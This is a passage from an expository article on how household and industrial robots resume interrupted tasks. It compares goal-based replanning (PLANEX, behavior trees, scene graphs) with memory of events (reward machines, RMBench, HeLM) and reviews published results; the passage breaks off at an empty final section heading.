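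TERMES avoids this problem because its robots only add bricks, so a partly built castle can't be the remains of a demolished one. Similarly, two apples in the gridworld basket couldn't be what was left of three. A shop could get the same benefit by using a robot only to fill shelves. A household robot that both fills and empties shelves would need additional information to determine which rule to apply.

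### Bricks that choose a goal

Some TERMES designs supply that information through the bricks. Werfel and colleagues describe a street layout in which robots decide the lengths of the side paths at random as they build. To end a path, a robot stacks an extra brick on top of it. Other robots that reach this "blocker" leave the path as it is. Without it, they could not tell a finished path from one that should be longer.

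The robots can also choose what to build at the end of each path. One raised brick stands for a small fort, two for a small tower and three for a pair of staircases. If there is one raised brick, the robots choose the fort with probability 1/3 and otherwise add a second brick. If there are two, they choose the tower with probability 1/2 and otherwise add a third, so each building is equally likely. Robots that arrive later count the raised bricks and build the matching building.

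In this case, the world holds a choice of goal that was in no robot's program at the start. If new robots with the same rules replaced the whole team after the second brick was raised and the tower was started, they would finish the tower. They would still need the designs for all three buildings and the code that links each design to a number of raised bricks, because the bricks only select one of those designs.

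A household robot could use a similar code. It might put a red card in the box whenever someone asks it to empty the shelf, and take the card out when it finishes. The scene graph would list the card along with the jars, and a rule could check for the card at 07:00. The robot could then resume either job from world memory alone, but only because the card served as a very short task record.

### How much memory a trail can replace

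Traces can also reduce how much an agent has to remember. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent saw some particular, different thing earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees a folded page, she knows that she has seen an unfolded one, so she doesn't have to remember having seen it.

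Their theorem makes this precise. Take a history *H* of *m* observations that includes an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. Remove that earlier observation to get a shorter history *H*′. Then

*I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = *I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′),

where *O*ₜ₊₁ is the next observation and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof splits the information in *H* into what *H*′ provides and what the removed observation adds. The second part is zero, because the artifact already reveals that observation.

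The theorem covers what happened and what the agent will see next, but not goals. A folded corner shows where Alice stopped, but she may have given up on the book. The definition of an artifact also requires certainty. Six jars on the kitchen shelf are not an artifact of five, because there may have been seven before.

Martin and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. They measured an agent's memory by the number of weights it could learn for each action. An agent with 16 weights per action earned an average total reward of 6,467 when the shortest path was drawn on the floor, while an agent with 64 weights and no path earned only 1,921. The researchers conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

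The researchers supplied that path. In a separate test, agents left their own trails, which gradually faded, and the benefit was much smaller. An agent with 256 weights that could see its trail earned 7,599, compared with 6,842 for an agent of the same size without a trail and 6,434 for one with 400 weights and no trail. An agent with only 16 weights gained little from its trail, earning 250 instead of 184.

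"Memory" has a narrow meaning in these results. Agents with fewer weights also saw less of the floor, so the path may have partly made up for poor vision. Simple landmarks and a path that led away from the goal at the end also helped some agents, which suggests that some of the benefit came from telling places apart.

The agents' goal also came from outside the path. In every version, they received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for other moves. Without that reward, nothing would have trained them to follow the path. Martin and colleagues also note that their paths don't show direction. A trail between two rooms looks the same whichever way the agent walked.

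### Agents with traces but no memory

*Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) directly compared traces with personal memory. Seven simulated agents searched for food on a 15-by-15 grid, and some could leave marks for food, danger, company and explored areas. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The score combines food, exploration and coordination, and weights food most heavily.

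| Agents | Score | Food per agent | Share of grid explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1,654 | 110.2 | 79.5% |
| Memory only | 1,564 | 104.2 | 78.2% |
| Random movement | 1,117 | 74.4 | 84.8% |
| Neither memory nor traces | 927 | 61.7 | 85.4% |
| Traces only | 910 | 60.6 | 90.1% |

Agents with only traces did no better than agents with neither traces nor memory (*p* = 0.65), and both did worse than agents that moved at random. Khushiyant concludes that traces are useless to agents without the memory to interpret them.

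The design of the agents may have produced much of this result. In the published equations, traces work mainly by strengthening or weakening an agent's existing memories, and the formula for choosing a move has a term for memory but no separate term for traces. Even good traces would therefore do little for an agent with no memories. Leaving a trace also uses energy. The traces did have some effect, since these agents explored the most, but the comparison didn't test how well they would do with rules designed to use traces directly.

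Traces alone looked better in crowded conditions. With 500 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, agents with only traces had a combined score of 104.6, compared with 75.0 for agents that also had memory, although the traces-only agents gathered about 14% less food each. Khushiyant presents this as confirming a predicted threshold of 0.23 agents per square, but the prediction contains an arithmetic error. The formula gives 0.20/0.0875, or about 2.3 agents per square.

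TERMES is a counterexample to the general claim that traces need personal memory. Its robots keep no record of which bricks they or others have placed, yet they finish castles because they have rules for what to do with the bricks they find. Khushiyant's agents had different rules, but all except the random walkers also had a job from the start. They chose their moves partly by how well each one suited foraging or exploring, so none of the comparisons tested whether a trace could give an agent a job it didn't already have.

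## If the goal is known, does the world state show where to resume?

A TERMES robot can take over a half-built castle because it still has the floor plan. The kitchen robot could similarly resume its work if somebody told it at 07:00 that the job was to have 12 jars on shelf_1. The graph shows six jars on the shelf and six in the box, so the robot would have to move the six in the box. It would have to move the same six even if a person had put the others on the shelf.

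### Why the history drops out

Whether a plan works depends on the present state *s*, the actions and the goal condition *g*, but not on any earlier state. Two robots with the same goal in the same kitchen therefore have the same plans to choose from, even if one has been working all evening and the other has just started.

Let *V*(*s*) be the smallest number of actions that reach the goal from *s*. Then *V*(*s*) = 0 if *g* already holds, and otherwise

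*V*(*s*) = 1 + min *V*(γ(*s*, *a*)),

where the minimum is over the actions *a* that the robot can take in *s*. If the goal is reachable, a best next action is any action that lowers *V* by one. With *c* jars on the shelf and the rest in the box, *V* = 2(12 − *c*), because each jar takes a pick-up and a placement. At 07:00 that makes 12 actions. If the robot had stopped with a jar in its gripper, it would have 11 left.

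*V* is 12 whether the robot put up six jars before the power failed, the user put them up last week, or the shelf held eight and the user took two down. The robot can also use the same formula to decide when to stop, and the formula accounts for changes made overnight. If the user puts up two more jars before breakfast, the robot has four left to move. If the user finishes a jar and throws it away, only 11 remain, so no plan exists and the robot should say so.

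The argument works only for goals about the final state. If a task also sets conditions on how the robot does the work, the robot needs more than a description of the present. That description must also include everything that affects what an action will do, such as whether the gripper is full. And it must be correct, which is the hardest condition to meet for a robot that has been switched off for nine hours.

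### Finding the place in an old plan

A robot with a fast planner can make a new plan after every interruption. That was impractical in the early 1970s, when the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS planned its actions and another, PLANEX, carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-step plan and over twelve minutes to find a seven-step one. PLANEX therefore searched the existing plan for the point that fitted the current state of the world.

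PLANEX stores each plan in a "triangle table". Suppose the goal is to have plate_4 in dishwasher_1. The dishwasher starts shut, and the robot needs an empty gripper to open it. The plan has three actions: open the dishwasher, pick up the plate and place it inside. This simplified table shows only the facts the plan needs.

| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by "open" | Made true by "pick up" | Made true by "place" |
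|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | dishwasher shut, gripper empty | | | |
| Pick up | plate_4 on counter, gripper empty | | | |
| Place | | dishwasher open | holding plate_4 | |
| Goal | | | | plate_4 in dishwasher |

The conditions that must be true before the robot can start at a given action are in that action's row and every row below it, but only in the columns to the left of the action's own column. Fikes and colleagues call this block of the table a kernel. For "pick up", the kernel contains "plate_4 on counter", "gripper empty" and "dishwasher open". It leaves out "holding plate_4" because the pick-up will make that true.

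| Facts in the kernel | What PLANEX does if they all hold |
|---|---|
| plate_4 in dishwasher | stops |
| holding plate_4, dishwasher open | places the plate |
| plate_4 on counter, gripper empty, dishwasher open | picks up the plate |
| plate_4 on counter, gripper empty, dishwasher shut | opens the dishwasher |

PLANEX starts with the goal and works backwards until it finds a kernel whose facts all hold. It carries out the matching action and searches again. If the robot restarts with the plate in its gripper and the dishwasher open, it places the plate. If the plate has slipped back onto the counter, the robot repeats the pick-up. If a person has already loaded the plate, the robot stops.

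Sometimes no kernel is true. For example, if somebody shuts the dishwasher while the robot is holding the plate, the robot can't place the plate or open the door. PLANEX then calls STRIPS to find a plan that makes any one of the kernels true. Here, the plan needs only one action, putting the plate back on the counter.

PLANEX needs the plan and the goal, so both would have to survive the power cut, but it doesn't need a record of how far it got. The method's ideas are still in use. According to a blog post that shares the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a 2026 conference paper used the original's backward reasoning and its way of generalizing plans to outperform the best current planning methods.

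### Programs that keep rechecking

PLANEX checks the world between actions. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) proposes programs that check it continuously. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules with the goal at the top. The robot follows the first rule whose condition is true, and changes its action as soon as a different rule becomes the first true one. The table of kernels above is already such a program when read from top to bottom.

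Nilsson gives two requirements for a program that always reaches its goal. Each action must normally bring about the condition of some rule higher in the list, which moves the robot towards the goal. Every possible state must also meet the condition of at least one rule. The table of kitchen rules fails the second requirement because it has no rule for a robot holding the plate in front of a shut dishwasher, or for a plate on the floor. A designer could add "put the plate on the counter" for the first case and "find plate_4 and bring it to the counter" for the second.

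Even then, the guarantee holds only if the robot makes no errors in sensing or acting. Occasional failed actions just delay the robot, since it drops to a lower rule and works back up. But if the camera wrongly detects the plate in the dishwasher, the top rule's condition is met and the robot stops.

Many robots now use behaviour trees, which began in computer games. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes them in detail. The program repeatedly sends a signal called a tick down from the root of the tree during a task. Some nodes check a condition and others carry out an action. A "fallback" node tries its branches from left to right until one succeeds or is still running. A "sequence" node works through its branches until one fails or is still running.

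A behavior tree for the plate could start with a fallback node. Its first branch checks whether plate_4 is in the dishwasher. If not, the second branch runs a sequence that makes sure the dishwasher is open, makes sure the robot is holding the plate, and then places it. At restart, the plate is on the counter and the dishwasher is open, so the first tick reaches "pick up". The robot resumes at the right step because each tick is independent of the one before, as *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) notes.

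In an example from Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when somebody takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick, the robot can see the ball but isn't close to it, so it approaches the ball again. The timing of ticks matters because, according to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), a tree that ticks only when an action ends cannot react to a fire alarm in the middle of one.

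Designers can also use nodes with memory, which skip a branch that has already succeeded. This avoids needless repetition, but it makes the decision depend on history again. If somebody shuts the dishwasher after the robot has opened it, the tree will still skip the opening step, and the robot will carry the plate to a closed door.

### Recovery from a stored state

These older methods assume the robot can check any fact it needs. A robot with one camera can't see inside every cupboard, so it has to rely partly on its world memory. Tang and colleagues tested this in VLM-DEWM, the factory system that reverts its record when an action fails. Besides its map of objects, the system keeps a list of subtasks and a note of the robot's current phase, such as "holding the gear".

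Before each action, a vision-language model must output the action, the facts the action depends on and the expected result. Software blocks the action if those facts conflict with the memory. Afterwards, it compares the expected result with the sensor readings. If the robot should be holding a gear but the gripper is empty, the system looks for the gear again and makes a new plan.

Tang and colleagues tested the design in a simulated town, where a robot wandered for 240 steps and the researchers checked what each system had recorded about objects that were out of view. They report 93% accuracy for the design, 56% for SAGE, another memory system that used the same language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and 29% for Gemini without a memory system. The unrounded percentages match 38, 23 and 12 correct out of 41, so the sample may have been small. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and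 positions. The result is good evidence that the system keeps accurate records given such inputs, but the robot had no task, so the test didn't show whether those records would help it resume one.

The 95% recovery figure comes from a real robot arm assembling parts, and it is harder to interpret. In the main results, 95% is the success rate over 60 trials, but the researchers caused a failure in only 20 of those, by making a part slip, adding an obstacle or moving the target. They report that the system diagnosed six of these 20 failures at once and 11 after several attempts. If the other three trials failed and all the rest succeeded, the overall rate would be 57 out of 60, or 95%, but the recovery rate would be 17 out of 20, or 85%. In a separate set of 20 trials, the full system succeeded in 95%, and its one failure followed a safety stop.

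The rival systems failed in every trial. The language model without a memory inferred from the empty gripper that the robot had placed the part, but the robot had dropped it. The gripper would be empty whether the part was in place, on the floor or still at the pick-up station. A record of the part's location would distinguish these cases, and the robot could then choose its next step without a record of how the part got there.

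The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, with 20 trials for each version.

| Version | Success | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% | 54 |
| No list of subtasks or past actions | 90% | 266 |
| No record of the robot's current phase | 55% | not given |
| No record of exact positions | 0% | not given |

The second row supports the argument that history is often unnecessary. Without its list of subtasks and past actions, the system succeeded in only one trial fewer, although it had to replan after every step and called the model almost five times as often. It presumably still received the instruction each time, since it needed a goal to plan for. The researchers cleared the map of the scene between trials, so the trials don't test a restart the next morning.

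### Comparing the scene before each step

A robot can also check whether the present scene looks like one in which the next step worked before. In *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026), the robot builds a scene graph before each subtask, such as "pick up pot", and compares it with stored graphs from earlier successes at the same subtask. The score averages how similar the objects and their states are, how many relations match, and how similar the pattern of connections is. If the best score is below a threshold, GPT-4o decides whether the scene is suitable anyway. If it isn't, the model explains the problem and writes a new plan.

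For example, a robot holding a mug finds a cup already in the coffee machine. It puts the mug down, moves the cup to the counter, picks the mug up again and continues.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator on RoboFail, an existing set of 100 failures, and on 150 new kitchen failures. They compared it with REFLECT, an earlier system that looks for failures after they happen.

| Method | When it checks | Success on RoboFail | Average time | Success on new set | Average time |
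|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | never | 0% | 84 s | 0% | 109 s |
| REFLECT | after the whole task | 64% | 142 s | 59% | 195 s |
| REFLECT, online version | after each subtask | 68% | 130 s | 67% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o with images | before each subtask | 47% | 162 s | 50% | 210 s |
| Scene-graph comparison | before each subtask | 72% | 111 s | 79% | 143 s |

Checking early saved time because the robot didn't have to undo a mistake first. The success rate was clearly higher than with the online version of REFLECT on the researchers' own set, but on RoboFail the difference was only about four scenarios in 100. In a separate test, removing the explanation step cut success from 76% to 38%.

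Similarity is a weaker test than a list of required facts. Suppose the graph contains only plate_4 and the dishwasher, and the dishwasher is shut instead of open. If "shut dishwasher" and "open dishwasher" have a similarity of 0.8 (an invented but plausible value), the object score is 0.9 and the other two scores are 1. The average is about 0.97, which is above both thresholds the researchers used, 0.85 and 0.9. The robot would try to place the plate, whereas PLANEX would have detected that "dishwasher open" was false. The method detected 94% of failures in one test, so such misses may be uncommon. But every scenario in the two sets contained a failure, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm in an ordinary kitchen.

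The method also requires knowing which subtask comes next. A robot that had lost track of its progress could work this out by comparing the scene with the stored graphs for every subtask, starting from the last, much as PLANEX does with its kernels.

### When the memory is wrong

All these methods find the right step for the state they have on record. If the record is wrong, the step may be wrong too. Even a small error rate matters when a job depends on many facts. If 20 facts are relevant, each is 98% reliable and their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

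0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The robot would start with at least one wrong fact about a third of the time. To be 95% sure that all 20 entries were right, it would need each to be about 99.7% reliable. The kitchen graph's confidence values for the plates and jars are between 0.93 and 0.96, which gives about a 34% chance that all 20 entries were right even at 21:40.

Errors in a home often occur together. One person who empties the box can make six entries wrong at once. If all 20 facts were always right or wrong together, the chance of a fully correct record would be 98%, but a wrong record would be wrong about everything.

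The robot can correct some errors in the graph as it works. If the graph wrongly lists plate_6 on the counter, the robot goes to fetch it, finds nothing and updates the graph. But if the graph wrongly lists plate_6 in the dishwasher, the robot has no reason to look for it and may report that the job is done. All the mistakes Thea's checker made were of this second kind.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces how PLANEX would cope with a bad map. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its map puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unmapped box, photographs it and adds it to the map. It then finds nothing where the map shows the first box, takes another picture and discovers that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together.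 When the robot finds the door closed, no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors. The robot then returns to the last step of the original plan.

The robot in this example recovers from every error, but only after encountering it. That is acceptable for a box on wheels, but a robot carrying plates might break some before it recovers.

Hidden changes also cause more trouble than visible ones for current language models. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) tested 15 models on 84 scenes, each with one undisturbed version and six in which something went wrong. The models received the goal as a condition on the final scene graph but saw only the part of the graph in view. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, succeeded in 78% of tabletop tasks and 83% of indoor ones.

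When the researchers undid part of a model's finished work, average success fell by only 2.7 percentage points on tabletops and 1.5 indoors. When they hid something the model needed, success fell by 10.4 and 4.4 points. This fits the argument about final-state goals, since a robot that can see the undone work can do it again. But these averages include several models that almost never succeeded, so the effect on a capable model could be larger.

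### What to recheck first

The robot can't recheck the whole kitchen before every movement. Tang and colleagues' system looks again at any object just before the robot handles it, however recently it last saw the object. They assume that fixtures such as tables stay put. For everything else, the system increases its uncertainty estimate for an object's position with each update cycle that the object goes unseen. The added uncertainty is about 3 cm in each direction after one cycle and 32 cm after 100.

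That rule needs to change for a robot that loses power. No cycles run while it is off, so at 07:00 it would be as sure of each plate's position as it was at 21:40. If the designer counted one missed cycle for every ten seconds of the night, the uncertainty would grow to about 1.8 metres, so in most kitchens the plate could be almost anywhere.

Looking at an object before handling it also won't catch work that the graph wrongly lists as finished, because the robot has no plan to handle those objects. A better order is to start with the facts for which an error's expected delay is largest relative to the time needed to check. This means starting with the highest value of *pc*/*t*, where *p* is the probability that a fact is wrong, *c* is the time that an error would waste and *t* is the time it takes to check. The numbers below are invented.

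| Fact | Chance it is wrong (*p*) | Time wasted if wrong (*c*) | Time to check (*t*) | *pc*/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates 1 to 3 are in the dishwasher | 0.05 | 300 s | 3 s | 5 |
| The dishwasher is open and not running | 0.10 | 60 s | 2 s | 3 |
| plate_4 is on the counter | 0.10 | 20 s | 2 s | 1 |
| counter_1 has not moved | 0.0001 | 600 s | 2 s | 0.03 |

The robot should first look inside the dishwasher, even though its next action is to pick up a plate from the counter. If a plate were missing from the dishwasher, the robot would leave the job unfinished without noticing, and the user would have to deal with it later. The same look would probably show whether the dishwasher is open, which matters for all five remaining placements. A separate check on plate_4 has no net benefit, and the robot will see that plate anyway when it reaches for it.

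## Which parts of an unfinished task leave no mark on the world?

A robot can correct a wrong entry in its graph by rechecking the kitchen, but it can't check for something that left no trace. Suppose a robot making soup loses power around the time it was due to add the salt. When it restarts, the soup looks the same whether or not the salt went in, so the robot may end up salting it twice or not at all.

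*Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses salted soup to explain state aliasing, in which two different histories look the same to the robot now but call for different next actions. The soup looks the same whether or not the robot has salted it, and knowing the recipe doesn't help because the recipe is the same in both cases. A robot can resume many jobs from a known goal and a correct view of the present, but for this one it also needs to remember whether it added the salt.

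### Actions that leave little or no trace

The aliasing in the soup example comes from the camera, which can't see the salt. The salt is still in the pot, and a conductivity probe could detect it. A scene graph with the entry "soup_1: salted" would also distinguish the two states, as long as the robot had made the entry when it added the salt.

Repeated actions are often harder to recover. In *ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a robot pulls tissues from a box, and no single picture shows how many it has pulled. A robot in *ReCAT* (2026) has to scoop twice and then put down its shovel, but the view after one scoop is much like the view after two. In *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (Chung, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot lifts a bowl and puts it back on its plate three, five or seven times, so the bowl ends every round where it began.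 Even during a single lift, a picture of the bowl in the air doesn't show whether the robot is raising or lowering it, just as a picture of the jar in the gripper didn't show which way the jar was going.

Elapsed time also leaves little visible trace. A pan that needs stirring for a minute looks much the same after 20 seconds as after 50. On three real-robot tasks that tested memory for places, counts and time intervals, the system in *ReCAT* succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the best policy with only a short history.

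A button that springs back leaves no trace of having been pressed. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reads from a card how many times to press a button. Once it has pressed the button and lifted its arm, the robot can't tell from the camera view whether to press again or stop.

### Why some tasks need a count

Take the task "press the button twice, then press confirm". Let *s* be the complete physical state when the arm is up and both buttons are out. Pressing the first button and lifting the arm returns everything to where it was, so

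γ(*s*, press) = *s*.

A robot that chooses its action from *s* alone makes the same choice every time. If it chooses "press", it presses forever, and if it chooses "confirm", it confirms too early. Choosing at random helps only a little. If the robot presses with probability *q* and otherwise confirms, its chance of doing exactly press, press, confirm is *q*²(1 − *q*), which peaks at 4/27, or about 15%, when *q* is 2/3. Better sensors would not raise that figure, because there is no physical difference to detect.

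The robot needs a progress variable *u*, which changes when the robot acts even if *s* does not.

| Value of *u* | After "press" | After "confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| no presses | one press | failed |
| one press | two presses | failed |
| two presses | failed | done, reward 1 |

This table is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of stages and a rule for moving between them. Because it also gives a reward, it is a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (2020) proposes using such machines to show a learning program how its task is structured. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) defines one by its set of stages *U*, a starting stage *u*₀, a set of final stages *F*, a rule δᵤ for the next stage, and a rule δᵣ for the reward.

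The task needs all three rows. After no presses, the robot should press twice and confirm; after one press, it should press once and confirm; after two, it should just confirm. If the machine merged any two of these stages, the robot would do the same thing in both and be wrong in one. By the same argument, "press *n* times, then confirm" needs *n* + 1 stages before the end.

The formula for the fewest remaining actions works again when the pair (*s*, *u*) replaces *s*, giving 3, 2 and 1 for the three rows. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory for the reward to depend only on the present. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that ignores history.

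Some tasks with stages don't need a separate memory of the current stage. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a state machine for delivering mail, with one stage before the robot has the mail and one after. A robot that restarts with the mail in its gripper can work out its stage by looking. The button task has no such clue, so if *u* was only in working memory, a power cut erases it, even if the instruction and the whole scene graph survive.

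Zhao and colleagues tested an explicit progress variable. Their system keeps the plan, the current stage and a count of repeated events in ordinary program code, while a trained model moves the arm. On three real tasks, success rose from 25.7% with the trained model alone to 57.1% with the code added. The code also guided the arm towards its targets, so the gain may not be due entirely to the count.

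### Jobs that end where they began

A process constraint is a requirement on how or in what order a robot does a task, and the final state may not show whether the robot met it. In a simulated test called Cover Blocks, a robot covers coloured blocks from left to right, then uncovers them in the order red, green, blue. The blocks end uncovered, as they started, so a planner with the goal "all blocks uncovered" would do nothing. According to *Memory Without Curation* (2026), the test requires the complete sequence and rejects steps taken out of order.

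A scene from the middle of this job can be ambiguous too. Suppose there are three blocks and the leftmost is blue. If only the blue block has a lid on, the robot may have just covered its first block or may be about to uncover its last. Unless the position of the spare lids shows which, the robot can't tell whether to pick up another lid or remove this one.

Designers can write down process constraints, but not as conditions on a single state. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) writes household goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. A formula can mention actions as well as states, and can join steps with "then". A program needs the sequence of states and actions to check such a formula, but only one scene graph to check an ordinary goal condition.

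### How many past observations does a task need?

In *RMBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much of the past a robot has to remember. Task Memory Complexity (TMC) is the smallest number of past observations that a robot needs, along with its present view and the goal, in order to act optimally. In symbols,

TMC = min { *k* ≥ 0 : some μₖ and π make π(*aₜ* | *oₜ*, μₖ(*hₜ*), *g*) optimal }.

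Here *oₜ* is the present view, *hₜ* is the history so far, *g* is the goal, μₖ is a rule that picks *k* observations from the history, and π is the policy that chooses action *aₜ*. Because the policy is given *g*, the measure covers only what a robot still lacks when it knows its goal.

Read literally, the formula allows too much, because a rule that can use the whole history could pick a picture of a raised arm after one press and a lowered arm after two, and that single picture would reveal the count. In practice, the researchers count events. They list the moments when the present view allows more than one reasonable action, find the past observations that would settle each choice, and remove duplicates. Ten people who had only the written procedure agreed with the designers' labels 96% of the time on average.

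RMBench has nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Five require the robot to remember one past observation. In Put Back Block, for example, the robot moves a block to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. The other four require it to remember several. In Blocks Ranking Try, the robot tries different orders of coloured blocks, pressing a button after each, until it finds the right one, so it has to remember which orders have failed.

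The researchers trained eight policies on 50 demonstrations per task and ran each one 100 times per task. One was their own system, Mem-0, which keeps the first image of the current subtask, a window of recent images, and a record of completed subtasks with an image of how each ended. Another was π0.5, a widely used general robot model with no such memory.

| Policy | Tasks needing one past observation | Tasks needing several | All nine tasks |
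|---|---|---|---|
| Mem-0 | 52.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% |
| MemoryVLA, the best rival | 19.6% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| π0.5 | 14.4% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mem-0 without the first image | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Mem-0 without the record of completed subtasks | not tested | 4.8% | – |

The two kinds of task depend on different memories. Removing the first image cut success on Put Back Block from 90% to 35%, because that image was the main record of where the block had started. On the tasks that need several observations, removing the first image made little difference, but removing the record of completed subtasks cut success from 28.5% to 4.8%, even though the robot still had its instruction and a picture of the starting scene.

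The comparison with π0.5 is less clean, because Mem-0 also learned from labels that marked the subtasks and where each one ended. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) makes a better comparison by testing a robot model with and without added memory of the episode. With memory, average success over the nine tasks rose from 18.9% to 96.0%. The model without memory succeeded 75% and 72% of the time on two tasks, so those two may need less memory than their labels suggest. On the other seven, it averaged about 3%, compared with 98% for the version with memory.

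Mem-0's scores are therefore well below those of current systems. *EvoMem-VLA* (Na, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports 80.7%, with a single policy trained on all nine tasks. Its system stores both the images and a compressed record of what changed between them.

A robot also has to detect an event before it can remember it. All eight original policies scored zero on Press Button, in which the robot presses two buttons the number of times shown and then presses a confirm button. A press changes the picture so little that Mem-0 often couldn't detect whether it had happened. When the simulator signaled exactly when each subtask ended, Mem-0's success rate on Press Button rose to 14%, and its average on the four harder tasks rose from 28.5% to 45.3%.

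All this evidence is limited in an important way because the policies work only from the current camera view and whatever they remember from the same episode. None has a lasting scene graph. RMBench counts a block's original pad as missing information because the camera no longer shows it, but a graph could have stored it. The results therefore show how much a robot loses with only the present view, which is more than it would lose with a good world memory.

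### What a scene graph could and could not keep

The missing information falls into three groups, according to what a designer would have to add.

| Missing information | Examples | What the designer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Past facts | a block's first position, the contents of a closed case | a history of old values |
| Events with no lasting visible effect | button presses, scoops, salt in soup | a count or log entry for that type of event |
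| Matters that are not physical | a promise, a ban, a cancellation | a record of what people said or agreed |

Past facts are the easiest to keep, because they were once ordinary entries in the graph and the software only has to save them instead of overwriting them. In *ReuseMem* (2026), a robot sees the contents and positions of two small cases before they are shut and moved. It later has to choose where each case goes based on its contents, then return one to its original place. The robot completed 13 of 20 continuous three-part sequences and did equally well in a second scenario with toys.

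Losing a past fact is less serious if the robot can look again. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as reading the production date on the back of a can. A robot that forgets the date can turn the can round again, but looking again won't show it where a block used to be. Forgetting which drawers it has searched falls between these cases, because the robot can open them again but loses some time. Banwasi and colleagues avoid this delay by adding what the robot finds inside a container to the graph.

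Events such as button presses take more planning to track. A log of changes to the graph, such as the one Bao and colleagues keep, would not record a press, because pressing a button adds, moves and removes nothing. A description of the scene after a successful press also fits the scene before it, so a checker like Thea's could report success even if the robot had missed the button. The designer has to add an entry such as "button_1: presses = 1" and a way to detect each press. The designer must therefore decide in advance which events matter, and few would think to include some of them, such as squirts of washing-up liquid.

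Better sensing of objects would not capture promises, bans and cancellations. If a user tells the robot at 21:35 to leave the jars alone, a perfect video of every object in the kitchen would be the same as if the user had said nothing. In the automaton for the job, the word "stop" moves *u* to "cancelled" and leaves *s* unchanged. A microphone could pick up the word, but the robot would still need to know whose instructions count and whether anyone has since changed their mind. Some systems store such commitments explicitly, but RMBench doesn't test for them because each of its tasks has a single instruction that stays in force until the end.

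### A written memory of events

*HeLM* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that keeps its history in words. A vision-language model checks the camera image at regular intervals for events on a list, such as "blue button pressed". When it detects one, it updates a short note and chooses the next command, which a separate model carries out. During a job, the note might read "Count: 2 (Goal: 3)". When the job ends, the system clears the note and keeps a summary of what happened, such as "Previous_Count: 3".

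The researchers compared HeLM with a version that used the same models but saved a picture of each event instead of a written note. On five types of single-episode task, HeLM completed 85.7% of the steps and the picture version completed 72.9%. When a trial counted as a success only if the robot did every step in order and then stopped, HeLM succeeded in 81.3% of trials and the picture version in 29.3%. The picture version often failed because it kept going after the job was done.

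Five other types of task are more like the kitchen case, because they require information from an earlier episode. The robot carries out or watches one activity, returns to its starting position and receives a new instruction. Each score is the share of steps completed.

| Second instruction | Written notes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button until the total, including earlier presses, reaches a given number | 90.5% | 27.6% |
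| Press the buttons in the order a person did | 87.7% | 0.0% |
| Wipe the part of the window that is left | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Open the drawer where the toy was | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Return the banana to its original plate | 97.7% | 22.2% |
| Average | 89.2% | 16.6% |

A scene graph with a history could also supply the past facts about the drawer and the banana. The press count would need a special entry, and the window might too, since a clean pane can look the same before and after wiping. The picture version saved one picture per press, so in principle it contained the count, but the model wasn't good at working out its progress from many similar pictures. Saving photographs alongside a scene graph may therefore not be enough to give a robot everything it needs.

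The written note clearly mattered, not just the division into two models. On six simulated tasks from Chung and colleagues' set that require counting or keeping track of a sequence, HeLM succeeded 45.8% of the time with the note and never without it.

HeLM can also record events that didn't happen. Errors in detecting events caused 64.1% of its failures on the single-episode tasks, and most were false alarms, such as recording a drawer as open when it was still shut. HeLM can't correct these entries later. It also needs a list of relevant events for every task, and the researchers did not test it on continuous quantities such as liquid level.

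These tests also don't involve an interrupted goal. The robot had finished the first activity before the second instruction arrived, and that instruction told it what to do next. When told to "wipe the remaining part of the window," the robot needed its memory only to identify which part remained. HeLM carries a summary of what the robot did from one episode to the next, but the unfinished target appears in the working note, which the system clears.

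### What the user might have said

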